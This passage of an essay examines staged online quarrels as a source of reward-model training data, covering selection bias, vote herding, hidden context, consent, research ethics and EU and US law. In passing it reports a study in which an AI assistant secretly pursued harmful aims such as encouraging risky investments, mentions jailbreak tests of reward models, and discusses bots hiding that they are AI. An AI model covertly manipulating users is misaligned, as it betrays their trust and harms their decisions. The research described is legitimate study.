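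The result reversed when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting the models' internal activity during text generation. Toxicity then fell as the share of 4chan data in training rose to 10 percent. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of a model trained on clean text and steered the same way. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough abusive text represents abuse more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress.

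The two findings are compatible. Xing and colleagues changed finished models and measured mainly how well the models reasoned, while the 4chan experiment changed the first stage of training and measured toxicity. Hostile threads could therefore help a model recognise hostility, if the developer has another way to teach it which text to avoid. Upvotes from the same threads wouldn't teach it this, because users may have upvoted the hostility.

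## Selection bias in provoked debates

A developer who stages an online quarrel collects data only from the people who join in. Suppose the post calling guests rude for taking off their shoes reaches 1,000 readers and 44 of them reply. The other 956 may also have opinions about shoes, but a reward model can't learn from opinions they didn't post. If the 44 think like everyone else, this does little harm. Otherwise the data has selection bias, the error that arises when the people or statements recorded differ systematically from those the developer wants to learn about.

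### Six filters

An opinion has to pass through several filters before it reaches the training data:

1. Whoever posts the bait picks the topic and the wording.
2. The site's ranking algorithm determines which users see the post.
3. Some of those users reply, and a few reply many times.
4. They write in a particular state of mind, which may not last.
5. Other users vote, often after seeing how earlier readers voted.
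6. Authors and moderators delete some of the text, and the developer discards more while cleaning the data.

Someone who wants replies will avoid questions everyone agrees on. A dataset of the resulting arguments may therefore contain plenty about abortion but almost nothing about whether to return a lost wallet. A model trained on it would have few examples of what people take for granted.

Contested topics also attract more abuse. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.4 million posts from 50 Reddit forums. The researchers trained one small language model to score how likely people were to argue about a post and another to predict how toxic the comments would be, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Political forums had a median controversy score of 0.39 and a median toxicity score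 of 0.22, compared with 0.20 and 0.09 in the other forums. Across all posts, the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, so many contested posts still drew civil comments.

Wording seems to matter as well. One post asked whether an abortion limit at around 15 weeks would be a reasonable compromise, and it scored in the 39th percentile for toxicity. Another, which accused Kamala Harris of telling Christians to support killing, scored in the 99th. A developer could probably stage a fairly calm debate on a divisive subject by asking a question, though the question may also attract different people than an accusation would.

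### Who sees the post

Social media sites mostly rank posts by how likely each user is to react to them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how this affects the posts people see. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed.

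Users rated the posts selected by Twitter's algorithm as angrier than recent posts, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political posts. They liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but for political posts they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm found political posts that people would react to, and these differed from the ones people said they wanted.

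A post may even spread most among people who object to it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. People followed accounts whose posts tended to match their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts had a slight negative correlation with those values (−0.15).

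Replies may explain this. Users liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched them much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm could learn to show them more of those posts.

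Epstein and colleagues say that this loop still needs a causal test. Their evidence on replies is also limited. They had labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of such reactions, so about 65 of the labels would be for replies.

### Who replies, and in what mood

Most studies of online debate reveal little about silent readers, who leave no text. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) solved this by recruiting people before the debate began. They assigned 520 consenting American Reddit users to six private forums, posted 20 political topics over four weeks, and surveyed everyone weekly, including those who wrote nothing.

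Although these people had signed up to discuss politics, 189 of them (36 percent) never commented. The other 331 wrote 5,819 comments, an average of nearly 18 each, and one person wrote 114. A developer who counted comments instead of people would give that person 114 times the influence of someone who commented once.

Participants who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent. But among those who did comment, the ones who found the discussions toxic commented more. The heaviest commenters also tended to be men, to be more interested in politics, and to feel further from the group's opinion.

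Frequent commenters may have noticed more hostility because they received more replies, so noticing it doesn't show that they were hostile themselves. There was also little abuse overall, with comments averaging 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*, discussion of the war between Israel and Gaza was the most toxic, followed by discussion of gender issues, prostitution and gun control.

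Bait probably makes commenters even less representative of readers as a whole. Qi and colleagues found that ragebait on X draws far angrier replies than other posts, and readers who dislike hostility would presumably leave such threads early. Those who stay may also write things they wouldn't stand by later. Someone who insults a stranger late at night for wearing shoes indoors may hold a more moderate view the next morning, but the dataset will include only the insult.

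Some people stay silent because they expect other users to punish them. Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues (2024) interviewed twenty Reddit users for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, a study of debates about gun policy. Fear of downvotes made them hesitate to say anything that conflicted with the group's norms. People who hold the forum's minority view are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

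Readers easily mistake a few vocal people for a large group. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,090 Americans, who substantially overestimated the number of these users. A reward model trained on every comment would similarly overstate how common the most active commenters' views are, because it has no record of how many people wrote the comments.

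### How early votes attract later ones

Voters influence each other too. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor showed this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no fake vote, so differences in comment quality couldn't explain later differences in voting between the groups.

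A fake upvote made the next person to see a comment 32 percent more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final score by 25 percent on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that they attracted extra downvotes but even more extra upvotes, as if users were correcting an injustice.

At least part of the fake upvote's effect was a change of opinion, since the same groups of users became more likely to vote positively. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post on his website, says that the researchers found little evidence that the upvote merely drew in generous voters.

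MIT News reported that upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not on those about economics, IT, fun or general news. Politics and culture are also natural subjects for posts meant to provoke argument.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit. A random upvote raised the final score of a post by 11 percent on average, and a random downvote lowered it by 5 percent. For comments, an upvote had no clear effect, but a downvote lowered the final score by 37 percent. The comment result conflicts with the earlier finding that users correct unfair downvotes. Reddit normally shows comments with higher scores first, while the site in the earlier experiment ordered them by time. An early downvote on Reddit may therefore hide a comment from the people who would have corrected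 its score.

The result for comments is less reliable than the one for posts. Each comment was supposed to be equally likely to receive an upvote, a downvote or neither, yet the analysis includes 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 untouched. Chance would almost never produce such unequal groups, and the three groups of posts are nearly equal in size. Comments in the three groups may have dropped out of the data at different rates, which would be a selection bias inside the experiment.

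People don't always follow the first opinion they see. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes an experiment at ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The organisers influenced whether a favourable or an unfavourable reviewer opened the discussion of a paper, and found no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted. But those reviewers had already read and scored the paper, whereas someone voting on an online comment may have thought about it only briefly.

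A developer should not treat 340 votes as 340 separate judgments. If his own accounts cast the first few, the later votes may reflect his influence.

### Deletion, cleaning and the Reddit Answers audit

The surviving text differs from what people originally wrote. Authors delete comments they regret, and moderators remove those that break the rules. The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview lost more than half of its threads this way.

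Ordinary data cleaning also removes material. Seckin and colleagues discarded deleted posts and comments, as well as every post with fewer than five comments. This was sensible for a study of conversations, but it excludes posts that drew few or no comments. It is hard to tell whether deletion generally favours one side of an argument, because the deleted text is usually no longer available.

Some late filters remove controversy. Reddit Answers is an AI search tool that finds relevant Reddit threads and combines selected comments into one answer. In a September 2026 audit titled *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each. They based the questions on posts in 20 advice and support forums, and compared the comments the tool used with all 14.7 million comments in the threads it found.

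Reddit marks some comments as controversial, and the comments that Reddit Answers used were about one-sixth as likely as the others to carry this mark. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1 percent of all comments but only 0.53 percent of those it used.

Much of this gap arises because the tool tended to select prominent comments. The typical comment it used had a higher score than 91 percent of the comments in its thread. When Goyal and colleagues compared comments from the same thread and adjusted for score, position, length and several other features, being marked controversial reduced a comment's odds of selection by only about a quarter.

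The audit also found that users' votes slightly favoured toxic comments, while the tool slightly disfavoured them once the researchers had adjusted for visibility. A developer who selected comments in a similar way to the tool would get a dataset that was calmer than the original argument.

Calmer data isn't necessarily more representative. A tool that picks popular comments reproduces the effects of the herding that made them popular, and it can't quote readers who never replied. Reddit Answers also tended to leave out comments that drew on personal experience, which may be among the most useful in an argument about how to live. The audit covered requests for advice, so the tool's selection might work differently on staged quarrels.

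### How unequal response rates reverse a majority

A simple formula shows how much damage unequal response rates can do:

observed odds = true odds × ratio of response rates

The odds are the number of people who favour answer A divided by the number who favour answer B. Suppose 300 of 1,000 readers favour A and 700 favour B, so the true odds are 300/700, or about 0.43. If 10 percent of A's supporters reply but only 2 percent of B's do, the ratio of response rates is 5.

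| | Favour A | Favour B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readers | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Response rate | 10% | 2% | |
| Replies | 30 | 14 | 68% |

The observed odds are 30/14, or about 2.14, five times the true odds. Thirty percent of readers support A, but its support appears to be 68 percent.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of these odds. If all the readers had answered, it would be

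r(A) − r(B) = ln(300/700) ≈ −0.85

From the replies alone, the model learns

r(A) − r(B) = ln(30/14) ≈ +0.76

The difference between the two is ln 5, or about 1.61. The sign has changed, so reinforcement learning would now push a language model towards the answer that most readers reject.

Collecting more replies doesn't correct the bias. With 44 replies, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for A's share runs from about 54 to 82 percent. If the developer reaches 10,000 readers and gets 440 replies at the same rates, the interval narrows to between 64 and 73 percent. The true figure of 30 percent lies outside both intervals, so the larger dataset only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The same would be true of a collection as large as the one behind *WorldPM*.

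A low response rate does not by itself bias the result. Suppose 300 readers support A and 700 support B. If 2 percent of each group replied, the developer would get 6 replies for A and 14 for B, and A's share would correctly come out at 30 percent. But A would appear to have a majority if its supporters were more than 2.33 times as likely to reply as B's.

Real ratios may often be smaller than 5. In Donati and Song's Facebook campaign, people in conservative areas were about 1.6 times as likely to comment as people in liberal areas. But the ratios from successive filters multiply. Suppose the ranking algorithm is 1.5 times as likely to show the post to A's supporters, those who see it are twice as likely to reply, and those who reply write 1.67 times as many comments. Together, these modest differences again make a ratio of about 5.

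A later filter can reduce the ratio in the same way. If cleaning removed half of the comments for A and none for B, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5, and A would appear to have 52 percent support. That is closer to the true figure, but it still wrongly gives A a majority.

### Weighting and bounds

A developer who knew the response rates could undo the bias by dividing the replies on each side by that side's rate:

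30 / 0.10 = 300

14 / 0.02 = 700

Each reply for A then counts as 10 people and each reply for B as 50. This restores the original numbers, but it makes the result sensitive to a few replies. If chance had produced 10 replies for B instead of 14, the estimate of B's supporters would have been 500 instead of 700. If none of them had replied, the estimate would have been zero at any weight.

Weighting also can't recover the reasons of people who didn't reply. The 14 who replied might all have had bad experiences with dirty socks, while the other 686 thought shoes looked smarter. The vote would be right, but the argument data would give a poor idea of why people prefer B.

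Someone who secretly collects replies usually doesn't know the response rate on each side. The collector might be able to see that 1,000 people viewed the post, but not that 700 of them favoured B. Finding that out would require asking a sample of readers for their views, including readers who didn't reply. Oswald and colleagues could do this because they had recruited their participants openly and surveyed them before the discussion. Response rates from one thread also may not apply to another, since a post about dogs in cafés can provoke different people to reply than a post about shoes.

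Pollsters face a similar problem and often weight responses by characteristics such as age or sex. This works if people with the same characteristics hold similar views whether or not they reply. That assumption is doubtful in a provoked debate, where people may reply because of their opinion. Reddit accounts also often don't reveal the user's age or sex.

Without the rates, the developer can still ask what the replies would mean under different assumptions. Dividing the observed odds of 2.14 by an assumed ratio gives the true odds, which convert into a share:

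| If A's supporters were this many times as likely to reply | A's true share would be |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 30% |

If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5, A's true share could be anywhere from 68 percent down to 30 percent, so the replies don't show which answer more readers prefer. A careful developer would leave this pair out of the training data or collect better evidence first. A developer with good reason to believe that the ratio was below 2.14 could still conclude that A had a majority.

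### Hidden context

Even a representative sample can produce a misleading reward model if it combines people who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who made the choice, their mood, or the standard they applied. In a staged quarrel, it would also include whether someone joined to get advice or to argue.

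The main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for students with low incomes. The users' feedback therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but could leave poorer students without information they need to afford college.

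Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose 80 percent of users are rich and lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent are poor and gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning it is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

But if everyone votes for what suits them, the reward model gets only 20 votes for the grant information and 80 against. It learns a gap of ln(20/80), or about −1.39, and so scores that information as worse. Weighting the responses wouldn't help, because the sample already has the right mix of rich and poor.

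Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the example, this is because a student who desperately needs the grant and one who is mildly curious about it record the same preference.

They also prove what a standard reward model does instead. If people compare every pair of answers equally often, it ranks the answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an answer beats the others. This can produce surprising results when there are more than two answers. Imagine that 100 people rank three replies about shoes:

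- 60 people put "always take them off" first, "ask the host" second and "always keep them on" third.
- 40 people put "ask the host" first, "always keep them on" second and "always take them off" third.

"Always take them off" beats each of the other replies 60 percent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 percent. "Ask the host" beats "always take them off" 40 percent of the time and "always keep them on" 100 percent of the time, so its average win rate is 70 percent. The reward model gives "ask the host" the highest score, although 60 of the 100 people prefer taking shoes off.

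Asking the host may well be a good compromise, but "always take them off" would have won by 60 to 40 if nobody had suggested keeping shoes on. A developer who plants replies under his own provocative post could therefore change the winner by adding an unpopular option, even if nobody changes their mind.

Averaging across two groups can also produce a score that suits neither. If nearly everyone in one country wants shoes off, nearly everyone in another wants them on, and the dataset contains equal numbers from each, the two answers get about the same score.

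Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a reward model to produce a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that annotators may have been judging by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators judged some answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They then checked the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

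An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of the jailbreaks. The best version of the new method did so for 13 percent when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of each answer's range of scores. It judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

This method would be useful for a quarrel in which both sides took part, but it can't detect disagreement with people who are missing from the data. If only A's supporters reply, the range will be narrow and the model will appear to have found a consensus.

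### Does strong feeling deserve more weight?

One could object that the bias toward people who reply is partly good. They may care more, and a fair decision should perhaps consider that. The Pell Grant example supports this, since the poorer students ought to win despite being outnumbered. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, but the effort of writing a reply might partly indicate it.

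The shoe example fits this argument if each of A's 300 supporters cares five times as much as each of B's 700. Weighting people by how much they care then gives A 1,500 and B 700, so A's share is 68 percent, the same as among the replies. The raw data would need no correction, provided that people reply in proportion to what is at stake for them.

How much people write in a provoked debate is unlikely to reflect how much they have at stake. In the experiment by Oswald and colleagues, men wrote more, as did people who said they often commented online, but neither being male nor commenting often shows that a person had more to gain or lose. Offering participants $2 for each day on which they commented made participation more equal, though it presumably didn't make anyone care more about gun control. Some of the people most affected by a question, such as women deciding whether to have an abortion,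 may also be the least willing to discuss it in a hostile thread.

Bait also creates some of the feeling that the developer then measures. People who reply furiously to "guests who take off their shoes are rude" may be angry about being called rude and have no strong views about shoes. The political posts that Twitter's algorithm promoted were angrier than the alternatives, and users said they wanted them less.

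Siththaranjan and colleagues want poorer students' needs to count for more, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A small group that hates its neighbours may feel more strongly than the neighbours do, but that is little reason to side with the group.

Strength of feeling deserves some weight when it reflects a real need, but the number of replies is a bad way to measure it. A developer could ask a random sample of people how each answer would affect them. They might exaggerate if they knew that stronger feelings counted for more. Giving everyone the same number of points to divide among several questions would limit this, because points given to a question about shoes couldn't also go to another question.

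## Consent: what people would have to agree to

A developer could in principle correct a dataset for who replied and how strongly they felt, but the people in it would still not have agreed to help.

### Four consents

Someone who joins a staged quarrel would have to agree to four things:

- posting publicly, where strangers can read, quote and criticise their words
- being studied, meaning that someone collects and analyses what they write or do
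- being deliberately provoked by someone who wants a reaction
- having their words train a model

Suppose Nadia sees the post calling guests rude for taking off their shoes. She replies that her mother cleaned offices for a living, and that walking across a clean floor in dirty shoes shows contempt for whoever mopped it. She is happy for anyone to read this, but she doesn't know that a developer's employee is recording her reply and votes, so she hasn't agreed to be studied. She hasn't agreed to be provoked either, because she thinks the poster means what he wrote. If she had known he was pretending, she might not have told him about her mother. Nobody has asked her whether a company may train a chatbot on the story.

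Training a chatbot on people's comments needs separate permission because it has effects that reading them doesn't. A chatbot trained on Nadia's reply might become slightly better at arguing with people like her, and the company can sell that chatbot. Deleting her comment next year won't remove its influence from a model the company has already trained.

People can also give one of the other consents alone. Posters on r/changemyview invite strangers to attack their opinions, but they never agreed to take part in the University of Zurich's study. The Reddit users whom Oswald and colleagues recruited agreed to be studied while they discussed politics, but that agreement doesn't cover a company training a product on their comments.

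### The case for collecting covertly

Someone could defend a staged quarrel with the following argument:

1. The posts are public.
2. People reply freely.
3. The harm is small.
4. Telling people would spoil the data.
5. The knowledge is valuable.

Therefore, a developer may stage the quarrel without telling anyone why.

The posts are public, which is a decent reason to let researchers read them, but it only supports copying threads that already exist. In Nadia's case the developer also caused the reply, and her posting it publicly can't justify what he did before she wrote it. A defender could point out that anyone may start a thread and that newspaper columnists provoke readers for money every week, but a columnist's readers know they are reading a columnist.

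A researcher who posts a new provocation is intervening, not just observing as he would be if he copied old threads. He can harm people even if he throws the data away afterwards, because they have already spent time being angry. Copying old threads can also harm people, for example if he publishes their names.

Nobody forces Nadia to reply either, but the developer has deliberately misled her about whom she is talking to, and she decides on that basis. The developer's best defence is that people rarely know each other's motives. A man who asks about your holiday may be hoping to sell you a timeshare. But some hidden motives matter more than others, and a reasonable test is whether people would have refused if they had known. The developer could ask a sample of similar users in advance. If most said they would mind, he could hardly treat a reply as consent.

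The claim about harm is plausible for a single post about shoes, but less so for one about sexual assault, since the developer can't know which survivors will read it. Small harms also add up. If a developer ran 10,000 posts, each drawing 44 replies that took ten minutes to write, the replies would take up about 73,000 hours of other people's time. A defender could point out that people waste far more time than this on unstaged arguments, and that the developer could stick to mild topics. This is a fair answer for posts about shoes, but developers probably have more to learn from disputes over abortion or religion.

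Counting only harm to individuals leaves out harm to the community. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, discuss a case in which University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, to see whether they would catch it. The maintainers barred the university from contributing and rechecked its earlier code. Even if no single volunteer lost much, the project could no longer take contributions from that university on trust. Similarly, forum members who never saw a fake post may doubt sincere ones after they learn that fakes exist.

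Sen and colleagues compare such experiments to medical studies in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Those doctors must also stop the infection from spreading to other people. In a staged quarrel, the other people include everyone who reads the thread without replying. The comments may change these readers' views, as Donati and Song found, but consent from every commenter wouldn't cover them. A forum's moderators could give permission on its behalf, although they are usually unelected volunteers.

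Telling people the purpose could spoil the data because they might refuse to take part or behave differently. Refusal is a poor argument for secrecy, since the point of asking for consent is to let people refuse. Changed behaviour is a more serious problem, because people who know they are training a model may try to steer it, as some people may have done when they answered Elon Musk's request for "divisive facts".

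Some evidence suggests that partial disclosure does less damage. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) altered Reddit threads for volunteers who had installed a browser tool. Warning volunteers that posts might be altered did not significantly change how unusual they found the posts. But this measured whether the posts looked genuine, not how people would argue under them.

*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (Zhong, Phadke and colleagues, 2025) used openly labeled bots to challenge climate change deniers in two Reddit forums that permit bots. Members still argued back, and they engaged more constructively when the bot linked to peer-reviewed evidence. But some replies were hostile, and Reddit accounts used in the study were banned. The label told people only that they were answering a bot. Measuring the effect of secrecy would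 require running the same argument with and without telling people its purpose.

The value of the knowledge is the hardest claim to assess. The company would profit from the data, and votes and replies in a provoked quarrel are a biased guide to what people want. Even flawed data might teach a model how people argue about morals, and a safer model might benefit Nadia too, but a company that wants the data shouldn't be the only judge of whether it justifies deceiving people. Secrecy can also destroy the value later, as the Zurich researchers found when they decided not to publish.

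Even if all five claims were true, the conclusion would also require that a useful result can justify deceiving people who would have refused to take part. Someone who accepts this for an AI company they favour may not accept it for a foreign government that thinks its own staged quarrels are valuable.

### What research rules require

American universities generally follow the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. Under section 46.116, researchers normally need informed consent, and they must explain the purpose of the research when they ask for it (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

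Researchers who only observe public behaviour are often exempt from the Common Rule's requirements, for instance if they record it in a way that doesn't identify anyone. The exemption probably doesn't cover researchers who start the argument themselves, because the Common Rule treats manipulating a person's environment for research as an intervention. When the people observed are children, the exemption applies only if the researchers take no part in the behaviour. This matters on Reddit, which admits users from the age of 13.

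Another exemption covers brief, harmless interventions that adults agree to in advance. It allows deception only if those adults have agreed to be kept unaware of the research's purpose or misled about it. The researchers must also have no reason to think that people will find the intervention offensive, which would be hard to claim about a post written to provoke them.

If no exemption applies, an ethics committee called an institutional review board can still waive consent. It has to find that:

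- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form.
- The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
- The researchers will give people more information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The shoe post might meet that standard, since people see ruder posts every day. The developer would have more trouble showing that asking for consent was impracticable, because Oswald and colleagues asked for it and still got hundreds of Reddit users to argue about politics.

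Under the Common Rule, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks of the research. A board could therefore approve a staged quarrel without considering what a model trained on the replies might later do.

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's code for psychologists, reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists also may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data. A developer who waited until after training to explain would struggle to honour a request to withdraw data.

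In its non-binding guidelines, the Association of Internet Researchers also asks researchers to consider what people in a particular online setting expect to happen to their words. As Sen and colleagues note, internet researchers recognise that debriefing participants, which means explaining the study to them afterwards, is difficult when they are numerous or anonymous.

These rules don't bind most companies. The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. Its definition of research requires an investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so collecting data to improve a product may not count. The psychologists' code, according to the copy published by DC Health, applies only to psychologists' scientific, educational or professional activities, so it doesn't bind an engineer who posts something to provoke an argument.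 State law can go further. Maryland requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects there to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it.

### The Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute over these limits concerns a study of "emotional contagion" that Facebook published with academic co-authors in 2014. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether their moods would shift to match what they read. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words.

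The effect was real but very small. In their own posts, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. When Facebook hid negative posts, the opposite happened.

The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. This claim was weak because Facebook did not add research to the uses listed in that policy until four months after the experiment. People who accept general terms when opening an account also learn nothing about a particular experiment, so they can't decide whether to take part in it.

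Cornell University, where some of the academic work took place, decided that its review board did not need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data itself. In a later expression of concern, the journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

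The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues defended the study, warning that condemning it would lead companies to run such experiments in secret. Facebook constantly changed what people saw for commercial reasons, and by publishing this experiment it had at least told the public something about the effects. This is a good argument for letting companies publish their experiments, but a weaker one for running them without consent, since Facebook could have asked for volunteers and still published.

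Facebook also did less than a developer would do in a staged quarrel. It withheld genuine posts from people's friends but didn't invent any.

### Three designs from 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much consent an online experiment needs. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) did not get participants' consent for *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, their automated accounts, some presented as human and others as bots, gave Reddit users awards worth a dollar each. Each award came with a message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so a user could be praised for clear reasoning regardless of what they had written.

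The experiment included 2,442 posts and comments, some of which received no award so that they could serve as a comparison group. The London School of Economics had given ethical approval, and the researchers avoided politics, mental health and other sensitive topics. The awards mostly had no clear effect on what people did next. Oda and colleagues concluded that collecting more data would be ethically problematic, since the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone.

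Their design preserves natural behaviour but gives people no chance to refuse, and most recipients may never learn that they took part. The researchers planned to debrief them through a single post on r/all, a feed of popular posts from across Reddit. They ruled out private messages because users were unlikely to remember the award. That reasoning is fair for a small badge, but someone who spent an evening in a fake argument would probably remember it and want an explanation.

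Mao and colleagues' browser tool protects the forum instead by replacing posts and comments only on the participant's own screen, so nobody else sees the invented text. Participants can vote and comment as usual, but the tool sends these actions to the researchers, not to Reddit. In a test with 219 paid participants, the altered posts seemed about as genuine as real ones, but the test used only two posts from a humour forum and could rule out only fairly large differences.

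Even this design involves deception, because participants believe that other Reddit users will see their comments. The researchers told them the truth afterwards. The main drawback is that the comments never reach Reddit, so nobody there can reply. A developer could use the tool to learn how someone responds to a provocative post, but not how that person argues when a stranger argues back.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people who consented to a study without knowing what the AI assistant was trying to do. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the assistant. In some conversations the assistant secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments, and in others a beneficial one. At the end, the researchers revealed any hidden aim and let participants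 ask questions.

Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved up or down by an average of about 16 points, so people evidently still changed their answers while knowing they were in a study. This average includes conversations without a hidden aim, so it doesn't show how much the manipulation contributed.

Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics such as self-harm and illegal activity, and acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated how manipulation works in more serious situations. Their participants also talked privately with an assistant, which is quite different from defending a belief in front of a hostile crowd. But for a developer who wants to know how people respond to a hidden motive, this is the most defensible of the three designs, because people could refuse and later learned the truth. The developer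 would still need separate permission to train a model on their words.

### The law on deceiving people

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation and requires disclosure of AI. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *AI Act update*, a summary from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

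If a chatbot tricked Nadia into arguing about shoes, it might have distorted her decision to reply, but an evening of irritation is probably not significant harm. A chatbot that posed as a survivor of abuse to draw out other survivors' stories would come much closer to what Article 5 bans. If an employee wrote the bait without using AI, Article 5 would not apply.

Under the disclosure duty in Article 50, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending law that summer delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty.

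The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) specifically mention bots on social networks. They also count AI content that prompts a person to respond as interaction, so the bot doesn't have to wait for someone to address it. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions isn't enough. But the duty doesn't extend to AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent, if that person is the one mainly conducting the conversation. How the developer posts would therefore make a large difference:

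| How the developer runs the quarrel | Would Article 50 require telling people about the AI? |
|---|---|
| An employee writes and posts everything | No |
| An employee reviews the model's replies, posts them and handles the conversation | Probably not |
| A program posts the model's replies and answers people automatically | Probably yes |

Even in the last case, the developer could probably comply without revealing the purpose. Under the guidelines, AI agents should disclose whom they are acting for, so Nadia might learn that she was arguing with a particular company's bot. She still wouldn't know that the company had started the argument to collect training data.

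The law exempts AI systems that serve only scientific research. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The exemption doesn't apply if the system is also in service for other purposes, and it's unclear whether collecting replies for a commercial model could ever count as purely scientific. A separate exemption for testing AI before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a live forum. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently.

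In the United States, the main federal rule is the older and much more general Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The commission considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and likely to affect their choices about a product or service. The bait misleads Nadia, but she isn't choosing a product when she replies to it. The commission could argue that the developer is gathering material for a commercial product, while the developer could argue that a dispute about shoes isn't a consumer transaction.

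Lying about data collection would be riskier than not mentioning it. The commission treated the Cambridge Analytica quiz's false promise not to collect names as deceptive. A fake account that told Nadia nobody was collecting her replies would resemble that case more than an account that never mentioned data would.

A California law that took effect in 2019 also, as originally passed, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that argues about shoes to collect replies isn't selling anything or influencing a vote. A bot that argued about gun control just before an election would be a harder case, because the developer might say he wanted only the replies, even if some readers changed their vote.

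## Provenance: tracing where the data came from

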